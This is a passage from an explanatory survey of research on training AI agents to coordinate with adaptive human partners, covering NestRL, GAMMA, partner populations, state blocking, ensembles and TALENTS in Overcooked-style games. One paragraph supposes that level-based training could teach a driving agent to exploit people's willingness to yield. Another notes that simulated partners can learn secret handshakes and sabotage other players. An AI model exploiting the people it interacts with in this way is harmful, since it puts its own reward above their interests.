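One possible partner plays 1 until the agent plays 2, then plays 3 forever. Another plays 2 until the agent plays 1, then also plays 3 forever. The agent could average 2 points with either partner, but it must make its first move before it knows which one it has. A wrong guess limits it to an average of 1 point for the rest of the game, so the best it can guarantee is 1.5 on average.

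These partners never forgive a mistake, which is unusual in a teammate, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider forgiving partners, whom they call open-ended. If the agent commits permanently to one action with such a partner, its long-run average reward from that action is the same whatever happened before. The impossibility result still holds, even though the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

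They prove it for an endlessly repeated game in which two players each choose one of N actions and score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For any learning algorithm, some forgiving partner makes the agent's long-run average fall short of the best single action by at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where N is at least 3 and δ can be as small as one likes. The minimum loss is about 0.06 points per round with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number grows.

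The proof constructs the partner from the agent's algorithm. If the agent eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled, then starts to match only the action the agent was least likely to choose. If the agent never stops experimenting, the partner works out how long each experiment will probably last and plays at random for that long, but it would have started to match the agent if the agent had persisted a little longer. A partner that combines these two strategies defeats algorithms that may either settle or keep experimenting.

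A teammate is unlikely to be this perverse, but ordinary learners can cause a similar problem. One well-known learning rule is to respond to how often the other player has taken each action. If the agent has played action 1 for 1,000 rounds, a partner who follows this rule won't switch until the agent has played action 2 for more than 1,000. An agent that tries action 2 for only 500 rounds would conclude that the action is worthless.

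The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that agents will usually fail with people. For some algorithms, no computer could run the partner that defeats them, so Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some algorithm can cope with every forgiving partner that a computer could run. Still, a designer who wants a guarantee has to assume something about how people adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest a cognitive hierarchy, in which people at level 0 don't respond to their partner, people at level 1 respond to level 0, and so on.

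### Training one level at a time

Biswas and colleagues use this hierarchy to train an agent in three steps:

- **Level 0:** The researchers write three programs, each of which makes one of the salads whatever its partner does.
- **Level 1:** Simulated partners learn to work with all three programs. They have to find out during play which salad the other player is making. The researchers train ten of these partners for the next step and another ten for testing.
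- **Level 2:** The final agent learns to work with the first ten level-1 partners. It doesn't know which one it has, and each partner is trying to adapt to it.

The lower level stops learning while the next one trains. A level-1 partner still adapts during play because it has learned to choose actions based on what it has seen the other player do. But the agent and its partner can't invent a code together, because only one of them is learning.

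A theorem in the paper makes this precise. It defines a signalling convention as a way of coordinating that relies on an arbitrary signal and fails with any partner who follows another solution. It then shows that no level learns one, under three assumptions:

1. The hand-written programs contain no signalling conventions.
2. Each learner finds the best policy for a group of at least two partners, and one policy exists that is ideal for every partner in the group.
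3. The partners don't learn while the next level trains.

Under the second assumption, the learner coordinates perfectly with every partner in its group. It therefore cannot have a private code, because an agent with one could coordinate only with a partner who shared it, and no partner in the group does.

The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, which may not hold. An agent that doesn't know its partner's plan may have to spend time finding it out, so there may be no policy that is ideal for every partner. Even if there is one, trial-and-error learning might not find it. The theorem also allows habits that a whole population of partners shares, and it doesn't guarantee success with people.

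### Success with partners who adapt

The researchers compared six agents that differ in how they keep track of a partner. They trained each agent first in the usual way, with the level-0 programs, and then with level-1 partners. The table shows each agent's success with level-1 partners it had not encountered before.

| Agent | How it keeps track of its partner | Trained with static partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
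|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Learns to identify each training partner | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | Remembers earlier games, with no separate partner model | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Predicts the partner's moves, forgetting after each game | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | Predicts the partner's moves and remembers earlier games | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | Summarises the previous game | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL | Learns its own summary of all the games so far | 63% | 82% |

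With static partners, the competing agents succeeded about 95% of the time. They scored much lower with adaptive partners, but every agent improved when it trained with them. NestRL's own design didn't perform best, so the gain seems to come from the training partners rather than a clever way of representing them.

NestRL's success rate was 13.5 percentage points lower with new adaptive partners than with those it had trained with. The drop was more than 81 points for agents that had learned together. However, NestRL's new partners came from the same training method as its original ones, so they were similar in kind.

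Results were similar in a second game, in which two players had to stand next to the same fruit and pick it at the same moment. NestRL succeeded 94% of the time with static partners and 86% with adaptive ones. Agents trained only with static partners succeeded 93% to 95% of the time with static partners, but 38% to 58% with adaptive ones.

An agent may not need this training if it can lead its partners. The researchers tested OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1, which had never practised with these partners. It succeeded in 89% of the salad games, significantly more than NestRL's 82%, but it had help from a written description of the kitchen and a separate program that carried out its movements.

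In a harder version with six salads, where each partner could make only two, the language model's success rate fell to 33%, while NestRL's was 77%. The language model improved from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth, so it was slowly learning what the partner could do. The other trained agents succeeded 28% to 41% of the time, but they had trained only with static partners, so this comparison doesn't show how much of NestRL's lead over them came from its design.

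### How waiting, leading and probing emerge

The agents learned to take turns at leading from how their training partners behaved, without being programmed to. The level-0 programs never change their plans, so a level-1 partner that commits early risks choosing the wrong salad. Level-1 partners learned to wait, and in 85.5% of games they committed to a recipe after the program did.

If two players each wait for the other, they get nothing done. The level-2 agent trained only with partners that wait, so it learned to go first. It did so in about 80% of games, and when it did, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84% of the time. Agents trained only with static partners went first in 23% to 46% of games. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026), an earlier short paper by the same researchers, describes such agents switching back and forth between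 recipes with adaptive partners, like the agent that alternates between bold and safe.

The evidence that leading causes success is less direct. Games were not significantly more successful when the agent led than when it followed (88.7% against 83.1%). But this comparison leaves out games in which nobody put an ingredient on the plate, where mutual waiting would do the most damage.

In the six-salad version, it isn't enough for the agent to lead, because its partner may be unable to follow. The agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while watching what its partner did. Partners typically fetched their own ingredient after 12 steps if they could use the agent's, and after 29 steps if they couldn't, so a slow response suggested that the agent should try something else. The agent almost always waited for its partner to handle an ingredient before putting its own on the shared plate,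 a move it couldn't undo.

These probes rarely led to success when the agent's first ingredient was wrong. In 61% of those games, the agent switched to an ingredient its partner could use, but only 21% of the games with such a switch succeeded. No game succeeded without one. The agent succeeded mostly because its first ingredient was right 87% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It played five games in a row with each partner, so it had probably remembered what worked in earlier games.

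### Twenty-five people in the kitchen

The researchers then recruited 25 people online to play the three-salad version. Each played two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE, which had trained with static partners. People could earn a bonus for each round in which all five deliveries succeeded.

| Measure | NestRL | PACE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful deliveries | 79.6% | 52.0% | p = 0.024 |
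| "The agent adapted its behavior" (out of 7) | 4.42 | 2.56 | p = 0.018 |
| Feeling rushed (out of 7) | 4.92 | 6.64 | p = 0.001 |
| "The agent proactively contributed" (out of 7) | 4.24 | 2.92 | p = 0.071 |

Deliveries with NestRL also increased over the five games of a round, while those with PACE stayed about the same (p = 0.008 for the difference in trend). NestRL and its partner may have been adapting to each other, or people may simply have learned that NestRL tends to choose first and that they should follow. The delivery rates can't show how much each side adapted.

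The study is good evidence that training with adaptive partners can produce a better teammate than training with static ones, though 25 people is a small sample. It is weaker evidence for NestRL's design. In simulation, PACE did as well as NestRL once PACE had trained with adaptive partners, and the researchers didn't test that version of PACE with people.

### Steering a team towards what works

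NestRL prepares an agent for one partner who adapts. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, May 2026) presents a method that also covers larger teams. The agent learns to recognise how the whole team is playing and to move it towards patterns that have worked well, instead of modelling how each person reacts.

The researchers first train a pool of simulated teams in Overcooked. Besides the usual score, each player gets a reward for influencing teammates. At each step, a program finds the action that should change the kitchen most, such as moving an important object. A player earns the reward if its action makes a teammate more likely to take that action within the next few steps. They had also tried rewarding players directly for handing objects over, but the players sometimes passed things back and forth without making any soup. The training also rewards unusual behaviour, which keeps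 the teams different from one another.

Next, a neural network learns to tell from recent play which team in the pool is playing. Its answer is a set of probabilities p(m), one for each team m. Each team also has a quality score S(m) from 0 to 1, based on its results. The current play then has an estimated quality of

Q = Σ p(m) × S(m)

The final agent trains with members of these teams and gets a bonus whenever Q rises. Suppose there are two teams, with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the chance that play comes from the better team rises from 30% to 60%, Q rises from 0.48 to 0.66, and the bonus is proportional to the 0.18 increase.

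Sheng and Paleja report that their method led to better team performance than earlier methods in tests with simulated partners, with language models playing various personalities, and with 30 people. Each team in the human study had two people and one agent, so people had to adapt to each other as well as to the agent.

NestRL's training partners have practised finding out what an unfamiliar player is doing. Sheng and Paleja's partners learned within their own teams, so they respond to the state of the kitchen but haven't been trained to adjust to a stranger. Sheng and Paleja's agent can only steer towards patterns that its simulated teams discovered, and people may have better ones.

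### People who adapt in other ways

In all of these kitchen experiments, everyone gets the same score, so a partner who adapts is nearly always trying to help. But a driver may adapt to get ahead. Suppose designers trained simulated drivers with two scripted cars, one that always drives on and one that always gives way. The drivers would learn to yield to the first and take advantage of the second. A car then trained with these drivers would learn to act like the first scripted car, much as Bully does. Training in levels could therefore teach an agent to exploit people's willingness to adapt, unless its reward also included their interests. Biswas and colleagues plan to extend their method to players with partly different goals.

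The levels also assume that people work out what their partner is doing and respond sensibly. *Becoming Team Members*, a study of how people and robots learn to work together, notes that people often adapt without realizing it. Someone may gradually start following the agent because it moves faster, or give up after two failures. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt without reasoning in levels, and that their agent hasn't trained for partners at level 3 or above. A person at level 3 would expect the agent to lead and might use that to get the salad she preferred.

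The simulated partners wait because they learned from programs that never compromise. The study with people doesn't report whether the human players waited too. If many people prefer to go first, an agent trained to lead could clash with them, and designers would need to prepare it with level-1 partners based on recordings of people.

People may also adapt over much longer periods than these tests cover. A round in the study lasted less than four minutes, while pedestrians might take months to learn how far they can push a robotaxi, partly by watching others. NestRL's partners can change what they do within a round, but the way they adapt stays the same. To keep up with slower changes, designers would still have to record people again, as in iterative modelling.

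## What is gained by using many human models instead of one?

Designers usually can't tell how wrong a human model is until people have interacted with the agent. They can protect the agent from some errors by building several models and checking where their predictions differ. In Azaria's seventh design, the agent consults a group of models, called an ensemble, before it acts.

The models can be neural networks that differ only in their starting weights, the random numbers that training adjusts until a network predicts the recorded behaviour. These networks tend to make similar predictions for situations that are common in the recordings, but their predictions may differ for rare ones. Designers can also train each model on a different part of the data, so that a few unusual people influence only some of the models. Dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. It switches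 off a random selection of the network's units for each prediction, so running the network twenty times gives twenty slightly different predictions.

Suppose three models disagree about the drivers in the yielding example, where the safe action earns 5 points.

| Model | Predicted yielding | Value of the bold action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8 |
| B | 80% | 6 |
| C | 60% | 2 |

The bold action is worth 2 points to an agent that plans for the worst prediction, so that agent plays safe. It is worth 6 points to an agent that uses the median prediction and 5.33 to one that uses the mean, so both act boldly.

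If the three models are equally likely to be right, choosing the action with the highest mean gives the best average result. The median ignores how bad the worst prediction is. If model C predicted that nobody would yield, the bold action would be worth −10 under that model and the mean would drop to 1.33, but the median would still be 6. Using the median therefore helps if model C is broken, but is dangerous if model C is the only one trained on data from roads near schools.

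Azaria describes a slightly different rule, in which the agent draws one action from each model and assumes the human will take the worst of them. With these models, the agent acts boldly only when all three draws are "yield", which happens in 43% of encounters (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6). With thirty models in the same proportions, it would act boldly about once in 4,400 encounters. Under this rule, adding models makes the agent act boldly less often, even if they contain no new information.

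Planning for the worst of the models' predictions reduces overestimation bias because every model would have to be too optimistic by chance. In the earlier example of twenty similar situations, a model built from three people per situation wrongly predicted that people would certainly yield in about eight of them. Two models built from separate groups of three would both make this mistake in only three or four. If both were built from the same three people, they would make it in the same eight or so situations.

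### When should an agent expect the worst?

If an agent's partner wants it to lose, she will look for the action that hurts it most, so a pessimistic prediction of her behavior is realistic.

With shared goals, the same caution can waste opportunities. Suppose two players share a score. The agent can make a simple dish alone for 5 points, or start a bigger one that earns 10 if its partner helps and loses 10 if she doesn't. Its three models predict that she will help 90%, 80% or 60% of the time. An agent that plans for the lowest prediction always cooks alone. If she would have helped 90% of the time, the pair scores an average of 3 points less per game than it could have, and the agent never finds out because it never gives her the chance to help.

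Azaria therefore suggests that the agent be less conservative when its utility and the human's are highly correlated. It might learn how correlated they are from past interaction. But a teammate's mistakes can still hurt the result, as in Carroll and colleagues' small shared-score game. When goals differ, people learn to take advantage of an agent that is always cautious, as they did on the one-lane bridge.

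### Training with a population of partners

An ensemble helps an agent judge a plan. Researchers who work on shared-score games more often use a partner population, a set of simulated partners against which they train a single agent. Each training game pairs the agent with one partner from the set, and the agent looks for the policy π with the highest average score:

max_π E[V(π, μ)], with μ drawn from the population

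V(π, μ) is the total reward when the agent follows π and its partner follows μ. Like the mean rule, this averages over partners, but the agent's policy can depend on what its partner has done so far. Suppose the agent in the yielding example can give up 1 point to slow down and see whether the driver yields. It ends up with 9 points if she does and 4 if she doesn't. If models A, B and C are equally likely to be right, this earns 7.8 points on average, compared with 5.33 for acting boldly at once. An agent that practises with many kinds of driver can discover this strategy by trial and error.

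In most populations, the partners are programs that learned the game without human data, rather than models of people. The designers hope that people's play will fall within the range the programs cover.

Strouse and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, Fictitious Co-Play, in 2021. It trains several agents by self-play from different random starting points, which may lead them to different conventions. It also saves copies of each agent at several stages of training. A half-trained copy is clumsy, so it can stand in for a less skilled person. A typical population has eight agents saved at three stages each, or 24 partners.

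Random variation doesn't always produce a diverse set of partners. *PopGen* (2026) reports that populations made by self-play and Fictitious Co-Play in Overcooked consisted mostly of partners who fetched onions. An agent that trains with them gets little practice with a partner who prefers to serve soup.

Maximum-entropy populations reward variety directly. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, summarise the method: each partner learns to maximise

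r + cH(π̄)

where r is the reward from the game, c sets the size of the bonus, and π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies. H is entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. If two partners both always go left, the average policy always goes left too, and its entropy is 0. If one goes left and the other right, the average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69. But two partners who each choose at random produce the same even split, so the bonus can reward indecision as well as disagreement.

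PECAN (Lou et al., 2023) gets more variety from a population by combining several partners' policies into one. A simple way to do this is to average their action probabilities. If one partner fetches an onion 90% of the time and another 20%, an equal mixture fetches one 55% of the time. PECAN's agent also tries to identify what kind of partner it has, which the next section covers.

Other methods reward partners for being incompatible with each other, so that they learn different conventions. But a partner can then learn a secret handshake, play well with anyone who returns it and sabotage the game with everyone else. CoMeDi tries to prevent this by also training partners in games that start from situations reached when different partners play together.

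Using varied human models helps only if they require different responses from the agent. Two partners who take different routes to the pot may need the same help. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* formalizes this argument. It proposes that a robust agent needs to master the set of best responses to all possible partners, and it cautions that using common measures of diversity doesn't always produce such an agent. Designers can also start with known human biases or reaction delays, as Bansal et al. and Simmons et al. did.

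### Generating new partners with GAMMA

Even a large population leaves gaps between its members. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* presents GAMMA, which fills some of these gaps with a generative model, a neural network that produces new partners resembling those in its training data.

The model has two parts. An encoder turns a recorded game into a list of 16 numbers, z, meant to capture the player's style. A decoder uses z and the player's history in the game to predict the player's next action. Training maximises

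E[Σ log p(aₜ | z, history)] − c × KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is high when the decoder gives high probability to the actions aₜ that the player took. In the second term, q is the encoder's estimate of z, and KL measures how far q is from a standard bell curve centred on zero. This term keeps the styles close together, so a randomly chosen z will probably produce a sensible player.

Each training partner is the decoder running on a random z drawn from the bell curve. A z halfway between those of a cook who uses onions and one who uses tomatoes might produce a partner who uses both. The agent meets a new partner in each game and learns by trial and error to score well with all of them.

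The generative model can learn from simulated players, people or both. Simulated games are easy to generate, and the researchers used 100,000 per kitchen, but they had only a few dozen short recordings of people. They therefore trained the model on simulated games first, then adjusted the decoder with the recordings of people. They also encoded these recordings, averaged the values of z, and moved the centre of the bell curve to that average. The agent then practised mostly with partners who played somewhat like people.

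Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games in two difficult kitchens, with nine agents in random order. In one kitchen, players can walk around a central counter or pass things across it. The other has a similar layout but offers both onion and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can spoil the dish.

| Source of training partners | Counter kitchen | Same source with GAMMA | Two-soup kitchen | Same source with GAMMA |
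|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recordings of people | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum-entropy population and recordings of people | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

GAMMA improved on all three simulated populations in both kitchens, though its advantage over the maximum-entropy population in the counter kitchen could be due to chance (p = 0.64). With human recordings alone, it scored higher in one kitchen and lower in the other, though the decrease was not significant (p = 0.07).

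Whether training with many simulated partners beat training with one model of real players depended on the kitchen. In the two-soup kitchen, without GAMMA, an agent trained with a single model built from a few dozen recordings of people scored 85.3, while agents trained with populations of simulated partners scored 27.1 to 64.0. In the counter kitchen, the agent trained with the single human model did worse than the agents trained with two of the three populations.

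Combining simulated variety with human data gave the highest average score in both kitchens. The researchers report leads of 60% and 43% over the strongest rivals, but based on their scores, the leads were only about 20% over the maximum-entropy population in the counter kitchen and 9% over the single human model in the two-soup kitchen. The 9% lead could be due to chance (p = 0.43).

GAMMA also depends on the games it learns from. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes in the two-soup kitchen, so neither did the partners that GAMMA generated from it, and the resulting agent did badly with people.

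### Looking for the agent's weaknesses

When partners are drawn at random, the agent spends much of its training with partners it can already handle. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead train a second program to search GAMMA's range of styles for partners that expose the agent's weaknesses.

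A search for the partners with whom the agent scores lowest mostly found partners who were no use to anyone, such as one who stood still in a corner. Planning for the worst has the same problem when goals are shared.

Chaudhary and colleagues therefore measured regret, the difference between how well a partner does with a copy of itself and how well it does with the agent:

regret = V(partner, partner) − V(partner, agent)

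Regret is the score a partner gets with a copy of itself minus the score it gets with the agent. A partner who stands still would score 0 with both, so its regret is 0 and there is no reason to choose it. A partner who passes onions across the counter might score 100 with a copy and 40 with the agent, a regret of 60. The agent could evidently do better with this partner, so it is worth practising with. In a test with a human proxy, an agent trained on high-regret partners outscored one trained on the worst partners.

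In a study with 40 people, the regret-trained agent scored 38% higher than GAMMA in the two-soup kitchen and about the same in the counter kitchen. This version of GAMMA was trained on a maximum-entropy population without human data, so the comparison doesn't show that searching for weaknesses beats using recordings of people. The reported p-values are hard to interpret. One is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which a test on 40 people could hardly produce unless it treated many measurements from each person as independent.

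Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, do without a stored population. They build each partner from the agent itself:

partner = ε × random player + (1 − ε) × copy of the agent

A partner with an ε (epsilon) of 0.3 makes a random move 30% of the time. An earlier method, E3T, used a fixed ε that its designers chose for each kitchen. Ruhdorfer and colleagues draw a new ε between 0 and 1 for every partner and give some partners a lasting habit, such as a preference for moving left.

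Their program creates 8,192 partners at a time, plays ten games with each and keeps the 512 whose scores vary most. If each game scores either 100 points or nothing, the variance is 0 when the agent always succeeds or always fails with a partner, and reaches its maximum of 2,500 when it succeeds half the time. The program therefore favours partners with whom the agent sometimes succeeds but still has something to learn. Early in training, it favoured partners who tended to go one way, often to the right. Later it favoured those who went the other way, perhaps because the agent had come to rely on partners going the first way.

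The researchers tested the agents in five kitchens with unfamiliar programs, including some that handled only onions and some that stood still.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 40.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 45.2 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 67.8 |
| E3T | 76.8 |
| Unsupervised Partner Design without habits | 85.6 |
| Unsupervised Partner Design without selection | 90.0 |
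| Unsupervised Partner Design | 94.4 |

Selecting partners added only about 4 points, so most of the improvement came from practising with partners of every skill level and with different habits. The method had no advantage in the kitchen where neither player can finish a soup alone, scoring 48.7 compared with 50.6 for Fictitious Co-Play.

Twelve people in the user study each played 12 games, one with each of four agents in each of three kitchens. They scored significantly more with the new agent than with agents trained by self-play, a maximum-entropy population or E3T. They also found it more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating. These results are encouraging, but the group was very small and everyone in it was aged 26 to 34.

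Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tried choosing the partners with the lowest scores. Like Chaudhary and colleagues' search, this mostly selected useless partners. Here the partners acted nearly at random, and learning stalled. Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge that their partners differ mainly in skill and simple habits. A clumsy copy of the agent still has the agent's goals, so it won't represent someone with a different goal, such as making tomato soup.

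### Partners who avoid certain situations

Kang and colleagues' state blocking produces partners who are competent but play differently from the agent. Each partner loses points for getting close to a particular situation, such as standing in a certain part of the kitchen. Its reward is

r − c/(d + δ)

where r is the normal reward, d is the distance from the situation it should avoid, c sets the size of the penalty, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the penalised spot is on the shortest route to the pot, the partner can learn to go around the other way. The kitchen itself doesn't change, and the agent isn't told what its partner is avoiding. The agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself.

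Some situations are essential. A partner who can't go near the plates will never serve a soup. The method therefore estimates ΔV, how much the expected score drops when a situation is blocked, and chooses situations with probability proportional to

exp(−kΔV)

At the start of training, k is 0, so every situation is equally likely. By the time k rises to 1, a situation that reduces value by 3 units is about 20 times less likely than one that doesn't reduce it at all.

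The researchers tested whether agents from separate training runs could work together. In one game, four agents must reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained with state blocking averaged 957 points with partners from other runs, while the best of five other methods averaged 236. In the Overcooked kitchen with the central counter, state blocking scored 168 and the best other method scored 107. Without the blocked partners, state blocking's score fell to 38.

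State blocking also performed best with human partners. Forty participants each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens, without knowing which agent they had. They scored highest with the state-blocking agent in every kitchen. They also had fewer collisions per delivery with it and rated their coordination as smoother.

This is a larger and broader test than the one for Unsupervised Partner Design, but how the other methods rank depends on how researchers set them up. Kang and colleagues gave Fictitious Co-Play 30 partners and the maximum-entropy method only four, and Fictitious Co-Play did better in the counter kitchen (107 against 83). Ruhdorfer and colleagues gave both methods 48 partners, and the maximum-entropy method did better overall. Kang and colleagues also tuned their own method separately for each kitchen, so its lead might be smaller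 over methods tuned as carefully.

### When all the models are wrong together

Using many models protects an agent only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model's predicted yielding rate is typically off by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 models is typically off by only 2 points. If half of the variance in each error comes from a cause that affects all the models, the average is still typically off by about 7 points, and adding more models will barely help.

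Shared data are one such cause. Suppose all three models in the yielding example learned from drivers who had met only a cautious agent, and they predict that drivers will yield 89%, 90% and 91% of the time. Even at 89%, the bold action is worth 7.8 points, so every rule selects it. But if drivers who are used to a bold agent yield only 60% of the time, the action is actually worth 2 points. The models agree because they learned from similar people in similar circumstances, so their agreement is not evidence that the prediction is reliable.

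Partner populations can share blind spots in the same way, as the CoMeDi partners did when none of them used tomatoes.

Adding more kinds of static partners also doesn't produce partners who adapt. GAMMA's partners react to what happens in the kitchen, but each keeps the same style for the whole game. A state-blocking partner keeps avoiding the same situations. The people in the GAMMA study, however, improved as they played more games, and about half had started as Overcooked novices. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) similarly criticizes agents trained with populations for adapting little beyond what they saw in their training partners. Biswas and colleagues addressed this by adding adaptive partners to the population.

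An ensemble can also account for people adapting to the agent, if its designers plan for it. One model could describe drivers who have met only a cautious car, and another could describe drivers who are used to a bold one. An agent that plans for the worst case would act cautiously from the start. But the designers would still have to record drivers who are used to a bold car, as in iterative modelling, or guess how they will behave.

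## How can an agent tell which kind of partner it has?

An agent that has trained with many kinds of partner still has to find out which kind it is working with now. It can do this during play with the rule that observers use to infer a person's goal, updating its belief in each partner type after every action she takes:

new belief in type k ∝ old belief in type k × P(a | s, k)

Here P(a | s, k) is the chance that a partner of type k takes action a in situation s. A type can be any lasting way of acting, such as a skill level or a favourite job.

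Suppose an agent's partner in a kitchen is one of two types. Gatherers fetch an onion 80% of the time and a plate 20% of the time, and servers do the reverse. The agent earns 10 points if it takes the job its partner leaves open and nothing if it duplicates her job. Washing up helps either type and earns 6 points.

| Her choices so far | Belief that she is a gatherer | Value of serving | Agent's best choice |
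|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5 | Wash up |
| Onion | 80% | 8 | Serve |
| Onion, plate | 50% | 5 | Wash up |
| Onion, plate, onion, onion | 94% | 9.4 | Serve |

### When she changes or fits no type

This rule assumes that her type never changes. If she fetches 20 onions and then takes up serving, the agent has to see 20 plates before it considers both types equally likely again. The fixed-share method corrects this by moving some belief back to every type after each update:

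wₖ = (1 − α)bₖ + α/K

bₖ is the belief in type k after the ordinary update, K is the number of types, and α is the share of belief that the agent spreads evenly. The table uses an α of 10%.

| Her choices | Belief that she is a server, ordinary rule | With fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 onions | Almost 0% | 7% |
| Then 1 plate | Almost 0% | 25% |
| Then 2 plates | Almost 0% | 56% |
| Then 20 plates | 50% | 93% |

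The drawback is that a single mistake misleads the agent more easily. If a gatherer fetches one plate by mistake, the agent's estimate of the probability that she is a server rises from 7% to 25%.

People change as they play. In an Overcooked study from *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people delivered a growing share of the dishes over repeated games with an agent. The agent could do most of the work alone, so much of this change did not show in the team's score.

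A partner who fits none of the types causes a different problem, because the agent's probabilities for those types must still add up to 100%. Suppose she stands and watches the pot, which gatherers do in 1% of their moves and servers in 2%. After seven such moves, the ordinary rule makes the agent 99% sure that she is a server, although neither type is likely to behave like this. The agent could catch the mistake by checking how well the server type predicts her actions, since a type that gives each of them only a 2% chance describes her badly, even if the others are worse.

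### How TALENTS learns its types

Designers rarely have a list of partner types to start from. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that finds types in recorded games between simulated cooks. The paper uses a harder version of Overcooked than usual, with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire.

For the version they tested with people, the researchers trained 24 cooks to have different preferences by rewarding or penalising jobs such as chopping, washing plates and delivering dishes. They then trained a generative model on 500 to 700 games, much as GAMMA does. The model compresses 50 steps of play into eight numbers and uses them to predict the cook's next 50 actions.

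Next, a program groups stretches of play with similar numbers into clusters, and each cluster becomes a partner type. The program chooses the number of clusters by checking how much closer each stretch is to its own cluster than to the next nearest one. In one kitchen, it chose 11.

The agent then practises with partners that the model generates from one cluster at a time, favouring clusters with which it does badly. During training, the agent knows which cluster its partner comes from, and each cluster adds a learned number to the agent's score for each action. For example, adding 1 to the score for washing plates multiplies the odds that the agent washes plates by about 2.7. The researchers also tried giving the cluster to the agent as an ordinary input, but the agent then behaved too similarly with different types of partner.

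With a new partner, TALENTS predicts what a member of each cluster would do next, compares these predictions with what she does, and uses fixed share to update its beliefs about which cluster she belongs to. It then acts as it learned to act with the most likely cluster. The update raises each P(a | s, k) to the power 0.2, which weakens the effect of any single action, and α is 40%, so the estimate depends mostly on her last few steps.

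Fixed share comes with a mathematical guarantee. Compare the agent with someone who knows the best type for each stretch of the game. If there are N types and m stretches in T steps, the agent's extra prediction error grows no faster than

√(T(m ln N + m ln(T/m)))

The extra error per step therefore shrinks in long games if the partner rarely changes. The researchers infer that, with an entirely new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest type it knows. This goes further than the formula, which limits errors in predicting actions, not points lost, and two partners can act alike but need different help. The guarantee also assumes that α suits how often the partner changes. For one change in 2,400 steps, a suitable α would be far below 40%.

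### TALENTS with new partners

Identifying a partner's type helped only when the program had divided the types well. In one kitchen, TALENTS scored 866 with the 11 clusters the program chose. It scored 651 with a single cluster, which left it no types to tell apart, and did no better with 4 clusters (620) or 16 (649).

One experiment tested adaptation within a game by replacing the simulated partner halfway through with one who had different preferences. A version of TALENTS without sharing kept its belief in the first partner's type and earned less than the full version in the second half.

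The table compares TALENTS with GAMMA and with a single agent trained to make the best response to the whole population. It shows their average scores with unfamiliar simulated cooks after all three learned from the 24 cooks with preferences.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Population-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
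| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

The test partners had the same general kind of preferences as the training partners, which favours an agent built to recognise such preferences. In the forced-coordination kitchen, where the players depend on each other for every dish, TALENTS did worse than the population-trained agent. The researchers think it learned little there because it kept practising with unskilled partners who seldom finished a dish.

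The size of the advantage depends on the training population. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on TALENTS, averaged results over three populations of 36 cooks. In that paper, the population-trained agent scored only 90 in the ring kitchen, while TALENTS scored 547.

In the study with people, 119 recruits each played a four-minute game with each of the three agents, all in one kitchen. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the other agents (p < 0.05). People also found TALENTS more fluent to work with than the population-trained agent and trusted it more, but the researchers report no such advantage over GAMMA. They excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. Judging by the test statistics, about 86 people remained in the comparison of scores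 and 64 in the ratings.

This is good evidence that TALENTS as a whole works with people, but not that it works because it updates during the game. The study didn't include the version without sharing, so the gain could come from how the agent trained. GAMMA also had no human recordings to learn from, although such recordings had improved its performance in an earlier study. The study also left out E3T, which trains with partly random copies of itself and did better than GAMMA in simulation. E3T averaged 549 there, compared with 606 for TALENTS and 374 for GAMMA.

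### Choosing among specialists

TALENTS adjusts one agent to each type of partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate specialist for each type and chooses among them during play. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe and intend.

They group partners by how well they work together. If A and B are two pairs of simulated cooks that trained separately, their similarity is

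s(A, B) = (score of A₁ with B₂ + score of B₁ with A₂) / (score of A₁ with A₂ + score of B₁ with B₂)

If each original pair scores 100 and the mixed pairs score 60, the similarity is 0.6. This measure groups cooks who need the same kind of teammate, even if they move differently.

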